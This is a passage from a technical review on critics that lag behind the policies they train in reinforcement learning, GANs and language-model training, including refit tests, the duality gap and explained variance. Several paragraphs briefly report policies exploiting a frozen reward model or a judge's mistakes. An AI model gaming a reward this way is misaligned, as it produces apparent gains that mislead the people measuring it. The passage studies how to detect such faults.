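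Training alternates between the critic and the policy. With the policy fixed, the critic learns to write critiques that lead to better revisions. The policy then learns to prefer its improved revisions to its first drafts. This raised an 8-billion-parameter policy's score on WritingBench from 72.3 to 76.7, and it worked better than training the critic once and leaving it unchanged. Training is anchored to the judgments of another language model, so the critic and the policy could both learn to exploit that judge's mistakes.

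### When the critic and the policy drift together

A simple model shows why faster updates cannot replace an anchor. Let $p$ be the typical length of the policy's answers and $c$ the length that the critic prefers. The policy moves towards the critic's preference at rate $h$, and the critic, fitted only to recent answers, moves towards the policy's at rate $a$. If they start at $p_0$ and $c_0$, they meet at

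$$\frac{h c_0 + a p_0}{h + a}$$

and stay there, whatever length would actually be best. If the critic learns four times as fast as the policy, the policy moves only a fifth of the way towards the critic's original preference. The tracking error is then zero, because the critic fits the current policy perfectly, and the critic is useless. Any steady pull on the critic towards the best length removes this problem, since the two can then come to rest only at that length.

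None of the systems above is this badly anchored, but a weak or biased anchor can still allow some of the same drift. The best check is to test the critic on evidence that neither model can influence. Hong and colleagues tested Cooper's reward model on a fixed test set, where its accuracy stayed close to 89.7% throughout training. That rules out a general decline, but it does not show that the reward model was accurate on the policy's own answers, because the frozen reward model had scored 89.4% on the same test and the policy still exploited it. Ye and colleagues checked the student instead of the discriminator. In almost every set of comparisons, human raters preferred GAD's answers to those of the untrained or ordinarily fine-tuned student more than half the time.

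Sharing weights between the critic and the policy could make drift more likely, because updating one also changes the other. *SAGE* (2026) limits this risk by using an outside program to check whether answers are correct. Its critic judges only formatting and the quality of plans and practice questions.

### Forgetting old faults

As in image GANs, a discriminator that trains only on the latest samples can forget old faults. Ma and colleagues tested the remedy used in image GANs, a store of past samples, by replacing half of GAD's discriminator batch with earlier comparisons. The student still trained only on its new answers. The change improved results in all 24 combinations of two kinds of student, three judge models and four sets of prompts. Average gains over GAD were 1.0 to 2.0 points, about as much as GAD had added for the Qwen student under two of the three judges.

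Before each update, Ma and colleagues also measured how often the discriminator preferred the teacher's answer to a new one from the student. In one run of 748 updates, the accuracy of GAD's discriminator fell below 50% six times, meaning it was rewarding the student for moving away from the teacher. With stored comparisons this happened once, and the lowest accuracy was 46% instead of 41%. They caution that each discriminator faced a different student, so the figures describe the discriminator and student together.

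The store held only about the last 16 steps of comparisons, so it could not keep training the discriminator on faults that had disappeared a hundred steps earlier. Its benefit probably came from smoothing out short-term changes in the student's answers. Ma and colleagues had the two final discriminators score answers from the student's earliest version, but they report only that the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.80. Checking whether each discriminator still scored the teacher's answers higher than those old ones would have tested forgetting directly.

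Written rubrics make old faults easier to track. In *When the Critic Falls Behind*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) revise a rubric as an agent improves, though they change only the agent's prompts, tools and memory, not its model weights. A criterion becomes dormant when the failure it describes stops occurring, and can become active again if the failure returns. Changes to the agent must also improve its results on separate validation tasks. On unseen tasks, the method beat the best alternative by 4.5 points with one model and 5.3 with another, but the alternatives differed from it in more than their rubrics.

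### Rewarding what both models find easy

A critic rewarded for improvement could learn to give advice that is easy to follow and to ignore harder, more important problems. It could also get credit for progress that the policy would have made anyway. ECHO's logarithmic reward addresses the first problem to some extent, and its comparison with unadvised second attempts shows that the critiques themselves have an effect. But ECHO, GAD and Cooper did not test whether the critic and policy had settled on easy improvements and neglected hard ones.

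*Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) presents a method for training models to build web pages. It first rewards the critic for correctly identifying which requirements a page meets, as checked by browser tests, and later adds a reward for advice that improves the page. Kim and colleagues use a judge to check that a critique identifies a real weakness, that the policy followed the critique, and that the same weakness improved. Their 8-billion-parameter critic did better with this reward than with one based only on the quality of the revision.

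Rubrics can also become too easy. During the policy's training, *AMARIS* (2026) uses a language model to decide whether a rubric needs a patch, because the policy is exploiting it, or an upgrade, because its standard is too low. Revisions can introduce errors, so *MetaRubric* (2026) compares revised rubrics with fixed judgements of held-out answers. The model that makes those judgements is not given the proposed revision or the training reward, so neither can influence its judgements.

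## How to detect lag and tell it from other faults

A critic can give bad guidance without lagging behind the policy. When Wang and colleagues froze a reasoning model and refitted its value model, the value model's predictions stayed close to random guessing, so updating it more often would have wasted computation. A test is needed to know whether remedies for lag apply.

### Why the training loss is a poor guide

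The training loss is an average over the samples the critic is being fitted to, and a large critic can memorise them. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) trained large GANs on only 1,000 handwritten digits, and the critic's losses on training and validation images diverged because the critic overfitted, which the training loss alone would not have shown.

A GAN discriminator's loss rises both when the discriminator falls behind and when the generator's images improve. In *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018) point out that each model can undo the other's progress, so the loss curves swing without showing whether training is working. The Wasserstein loss is more informative, but only because, as Arjovsky and colleagues note, their algorithm trains the critic relatively well before each generator update.

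The loss of a critic like TD3's can also be low when its predictions are wrong, because its training target contains those predictions. The loss approximates the Bellman error, the difference between a prediction and the reward plus the discounted next prediction. If every prediction is too low by 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the errors nearly cancel and the Bellman error is only 0.01. A lagging critic has this uniform error when the policy has improved by the same amount everywhere. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) proves that, at this discount factor, an average Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere between about 0.5 and 100. In the paper's experiments, critics trained to minimise the Bellman error directly had a lower Bellman error but a higher value error than critics trained iteratively, even on data from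 the policy they were evaluating.

### Error on fresh samples

The easiest useful test is to generate new samples from the current policy, using prompts or starting states kept out of training, and compare the critic's predictions with what happened. The next step is to repeat this with an older saved policy. A lagging critic makes smaller errors on the older policy than on the current one.

Raw losses can mislead because random outcomes set a minimum loss that no critic can beat. If a policy solves a problem half the time, a critic that correctly predicts 0.5 still has an average squared error of 0.25. If an older policy solved the problem 10% of the time, the minimum was 0.09, so perfect critics for the two policies would have very different losses. Sampling several answers to each prompt and averaging the variance of their rewards within each prompt gives an estimate of this minimum. Subtracting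 it from the critic's loss leaves the excess error, which a better critic could remove.

*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) crossed nine saved critics with ten saved policies. Each policy answered the same 512 problems 32 times, and every critic scored every answer. Using the same problems throughout keeps a change in difficulty from looking like a change in the policy. A grid like this could also measure lag. If a critic saved at step 500 has its lowest excess error on the policy from step 400, it trails by about 100 steps. The grid required more than 160,000 answers. Depending on the policy, between 19% and 54% of the answers hit the length limit. The critics ranked finished answers less accurately than all answers, so some of their apparent skill probably came from recognising answers that would hit the limit.

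For a reward model, the test also needs new preference labels or scores from a gold model. The reward model's scores can be compared with these answer by answer, or as distributions using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

*S3AC* (2026) shows how far a policy's outputs can move from what a critic has learned. The initial policy got 5.0% of its answers longer than 24,000 tokens right, compared with 61.8% for the policy at step 1,600. A critic fitted to the initial policy would learn that very long answers are almost always wrong. Early in training, such a critic predicted rewards less well than one pretrained on policies of several strengths, but the difference narrowed as it trained on new answers.

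Higher error on the current policy does not prove that the critic is lagging, because the new outputs may be harder for a critic of that size to judge. Only refitting the critic can show whether they are.

### The refit test

The refit test has four steps:

1. Freeze the policy, generate a large set of new samples and set some aside for testing.
2. Measure the current critic's loss on the test samples.
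3. Train a copy of the critic on the other samples until its test loss stops falling.
4. Train a larger critic on the same samples and measure its test loss too.

Suppose the three losses are 0.40, 0.25 and 0.20 (invented figures). The 0.15 drop after refitting is lag, and the further 0.05 drop is misfit from too little capacity. The remaining 0.20 may not be a fault. If repeated sampling puts the floor at 0.18, better data or a better objective could remove only 0.02. The 0.15 refit gap needs no correction for the floor, because the policy is the same in both measurements.

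Refitting can also improve a critic that never learned its task properly. If the critic's excess error was just as large on the older policy it last trained on, the problem began before the policy changed. It also helps to train a new critic of the same size from scratch. If the new critic beats the refitted copy, the old network has probably lost some of its ability to learn, as in the robot-control experiments where resets helped.

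The refit test can miss a wrong training target, because the refitted critic learns the same target. Gonzalez describes a case in which training discarded answers that hit the length limit. When the critic skipped them too, it learned the average reward of finished answers only, and the policy lost its incentive to finish. In a coding run, the reward for finished answers rose while nearly all answers came to exceed the limit. Refitting on the same filtered data would not reveal this problem, so the test samples have to include everything the policy produces.

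The closest published equivalent for GANs is in *Investigating Under and Overfitting in Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), by Adlam, Weill and Kapoor. They trained two extra discriminators. The auxiliary discriminator learned alongside the original, against the same changing generator, but gave the generator no gradient. The independent discriminator learned from scratch on the finished generator until it converged. On small photographs from CIFAR-10, the original discriminator separated generated images from real test images no better than a random discriminator did. Both extra discriminators could separate them, with broadly similar results.

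The auxiliary discriminator kept up with the same target as the original discriminator, using the same number of updates. The generator had therefore probably learned to exploit the particular discriminator that trained it, although Adlam and colleagues describe the result as underfitting. A refit test on the original discriminator alone would have shown a large gap and wrongly suggested that the target was moving too fast. A second critic that gives the policy no signal is therefore a useful control. If it also falls behind, the policy is moving too fast for critics of that kind.

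The compute needed for the refit test limits how often anyone can run it. The independent discriminator took 100,000 updates, compared with 500,000 training steps for the GAN. But in diffusion distillation, Peng and colleagues already pause the generator at intervals to train only the fake score. Recording the fake score's loss on held-out images before and after each pause would give a partial refit gap with almost no extra compute.

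Theorists similarly separate error caused by policy drift from other critic error in their proofs. *Fused Constrained Policy Reuse Optimization for Wireless Resource Allocation* (2026) compares the real critic with a hypothetical one trained on a frozen policy for the latest stretch of updates. It bounds the hypothetical critic's remaining error separately from the error due to policy drift.

### The duality gap

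The duality gap extends the refit test to both halves of a GAN. Let $L(\theta,\psi)$ again be the loss that the discriminator $\psi$ maximises and the generator $\theta$ minimises. Then

$$\text{DG}(\theta,\psi) = \max_{\psi'} L(\theta,\psi') - \min_{\theta'} L(\theta',\psi).$$

The gap is never negative, and it is zero at an equilibrium, where neither model can improve against the other. Adding and subtracting the current loss shows what it has to do with lag:

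$$\text{DG} = \big[\max_{\psi'} L(\theta,\psi') - L(\theta,\psi)\big] + \big[L(\theta,\psi) - \min_{\theta'} L(\theta',\psi)\big].$$

The duality gap is the sum of the discriminator's refit gap and the amount a new generator could gain against the current discriminator. Either can make the duality gap large, so anyone looking for lag should record the two separately.

Nobody can compute the maximum and minimum exactly for neural networks, so Grnarova and colleagues estimate them by copying each network and training the copy for a fixed number of steps against the frozen opponent. They use separate data to train the GAN, train the copies and measure the gap. On CIFAR-10, estimating the gap took 27 seconds, compared with 120 for FID.

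In three stable runs on clusters of points, the final gaps were between 0.03 and 0.14, and the generator covered every cluster. In three unstable runs, the gaps were between 1.22 and 13, and the generator covered only one to three clusters. When a generator settled permanently on a single handwritten digit, the gap stayed flat but well above zero, so the level of the gap matters as well as its trend.

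Another set of runs, on eight clusters, shows that a large gap alone does not establish lag. In three runs, the discriminator's learning rate was 10 to 50 times the generator's, and the generator covered all eight clusters with gaps of at most 0.06. With equal rates, the generator collapsed to one cluster and the gap exceeded 10, as one would expect from lag. But the generator also collapsed, again with a gap above 10, in a run where the discriminator's rate was ten times the generator's and both rates were low.

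On CIFAR-10, the gap correlated strongly with FID for GANs with a regularised discriminator (0.87 to 0.94) but weakly for one without (0.32). The first term of the original formula, which measures only the generator, still had a correlation of 0.88. Grnarova and colleagues suggest that the generator may have been improving while the discriminator got worse.

*On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (2020) reports that the approximation cannot distinguish a true equilibrium from other points where training stalls, because the copies start at the same point and get stuck there too. Perturbing the copies slightly before training them helps. The survey *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) also describes a "proximal" version of the gap for GANs in general.

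### Explained variance

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, rewrite explained variance, which Bai and colleagues used for value models that start out behind, as

$$\text{EV} = \frac{S - E}{S + N},$$

where $S$ is the variance of the true values across states, $E$ is the variance of the critic's errors and $N$ is the noise in the outcomes. Below zero, the critic adds more noise to the policy's updates than a constant prediction would.

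Even a perfect critic can have an explained variance well below 1. If a policy solves half its problems 30% of the time and the other half 70%, then $S = 0.04$ and $N = 0.21$, so the highest possible explained variance is 0.16. If the success rates are 5% and 95%, the maximum is 0.81. Explained variance can therefore rise or fall during training just because the policy's success rates changed.

Explained variance also misses the simplest kind of lag. If the policy improves by 0.3 on every prompt and the critic does not change, every prediction is 0.3 too low, but the variance of the errors stays the same. Detecting this lag requires plotting the average error on the same chart. AUC, which *Limite 1B* (2026) tracks alongside explained variance, has a similar weakness because it measures only how well the critic ranks answers. In *Unlocking the Critic*, a critic could already rank answers at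 step 200, but its values were still unusable as probabilities.

Low explained variance harms the policy. Pan and colleagues added noise to a trained critic's output, and performance fell steadily as the noise grew. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, explained variance stayed low for about the first 150 steps of ordinary PPO. Training the critic alone for 200 steps beforehand made learning faster and steadier, which suggests the cause was a cold start more than lag. Their method uses the critic only when explained variance is above zero and otherwise uses the batch average. It solved 60% of the puzzles, compared with 31% for PPO.

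High explained variance is no guarantee either, because a collapsed policy may be easy to predict. In *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a version of PPO had explained variance above 0.95 late in each run, after its reward had collapsed. Gonzalez saw one critic's explained variance approach 1 only after its policy collapsed.

A critic can also score low because its input lacks information. *Le Critique* (2026) reports that explained variance rose in every environment when the value model was given privileged information. The ordinary value model's shortfall was misfit, since more updates could not supply the information missing from its input.

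### Comparing learned values with true ones

In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) tested the value networks used by PPO and its predecessor TRPO in simulated robot control. The networks closely matched their own training targets, even on held-out data, but their predictions on held-out states differed from the true values by about 50%.

The critic's errors look more like overfitting to small batches than lag. Its error against actual returns was quite small on the states used for training, whereas a lagging critic should be wrong on those states as well as on new ones. Marchesini and Amato (2023), in *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search*, also blame local optima, where training gets stuck. They got better predictions and higher rewards by searching among perturbed copies of the value network.

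Ilyas and colleagues fitted a value function to 5 million steps from the current policy, about 2,400 times the size of a normal batch. It reduced noise in the policy's gradient far more than the ordinary network did. This was in effect a refit test, but it added so much data that it can't show whether the ordinary critic needed more updates or more samples. The ordinary network still helped, since agents without any baseline earned almost ten times less reward.

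On small problems, researchers can measure tracking error more directly by comparing the critic with a computed reference solution. Nobody can compute such references for a large neural network. *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately started its critics far from the right answer and computed reference solutions at 26 points in each run. Averaged over ten runs, the weighted squared distance from the references fell from 416 to 0.19 while the policy and reward kept changing.

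*Continuous-Time Policy Gradient from Discrete Data* (2026) plots how far the critic is from satisfying the equation that defines the correct value. Each policy update changes the equation, but the error repeatedly fell back to a low level as the critic trained. The paper also compares the final values with Monte Carlo estimates. This matters because an equation error, like a Bellman error, can be small while the values are wrong.

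For language models, *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) measured explained variance on held-out samples every 50 PPO steps. Explained variance rose from 0.52 to 0.79 with a 7-billion-parameter model and from 0.48 to 0.76 with a 3-billion-parameter one. A critic falling badly behind the policy would be unlikely to produce that trend.

### From symptom to test

The table of PPO symptoms in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists stale data as a possible cause of heavy clipping but does not list a lagging critic. The table below adds lag and the faults most easily confused with it.

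| Symptom | Likely cause | Deciding test | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess error is lower on an older policy than on the current one | Lag | Refit on the frozen policy | Inference |
| Excess error remains after refitting | Misfit | Try a larger critic, more data or more input | Tested on reasoning models |
| Error is low on training samples but high on new ones from the same policy | Overfitting | Refit with more samples | Overfitting seen in GANs; remedy inferred |
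| A new network beats the refitted one | Old network has stopped learning well | Reset the critic | Resets tested in robot control |
| Learned reward rises while true reward falls | Exploited reward model | Label current outputs and refit | Tested with gold models |
| Critic is accurate on fresh samples but clipping is heavy | Stale data | Train without a delay | Inference |
| Swings continue however many critic updates there are | Unstable game | Add a gradient penalty | Proved for the Dirac-GAN |

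### Setting the update ratio

If the refit test finds lag, it can also guide the choice of update ratio:

1. Save a checkpoint from the middle of training and another from near the end, and measure the refit gap at each.
2. Continue training from each checkpoint with twice as many critic updates per policy update, then measure the gap again.
3. Keep doubling until the gap stops shrinking by more than it varies between random seeds, and go back to the smallest ratio that did as well.
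4. Return to the original ratio, reduce the policy's learning rate until the gap is equally small, and compare how much computation each option needs to reach the same true performance.

The simple model of lag shows why the last two steps are alternatives. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a bound of the same form for a critic whose target moves as training changes the reward function.

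Adding critic updates will often take fewer resources than slowing the policy. Suppose a policy update takes $p$ resources, including its samples, and a critic update takes $c$, with $n$ critic updates per policy update. Doubling the critic updates raises the total for a round from $p + nc$ to $p + 2nc$. Halving the policy's step size means running two rounds to cover the same distance, which takes $2p + 2nc$. Slowing the policy can still take fewer resources if some policy updates were wasted, as in TD3, or if extra critic updates need expensive new labels.

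Experiments support parts of this procedure. In DMD2, five fake-score updates were enough to stop the brightness swings. Gonzalez varied the number of critic updates per batch of 512 answers, lowering the learning rate as the number rose. More updates brought explained variance above zero sooner, but four or eight updates gave the best values later. With more updates, each one used a smaller share of the batch and was therefore noisier.

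The stopping rule is an inference, and nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure. The rule is also unsuitable for the original GAN loss, because a discriminator with no refit gap may leave the generator without a useful gradient.
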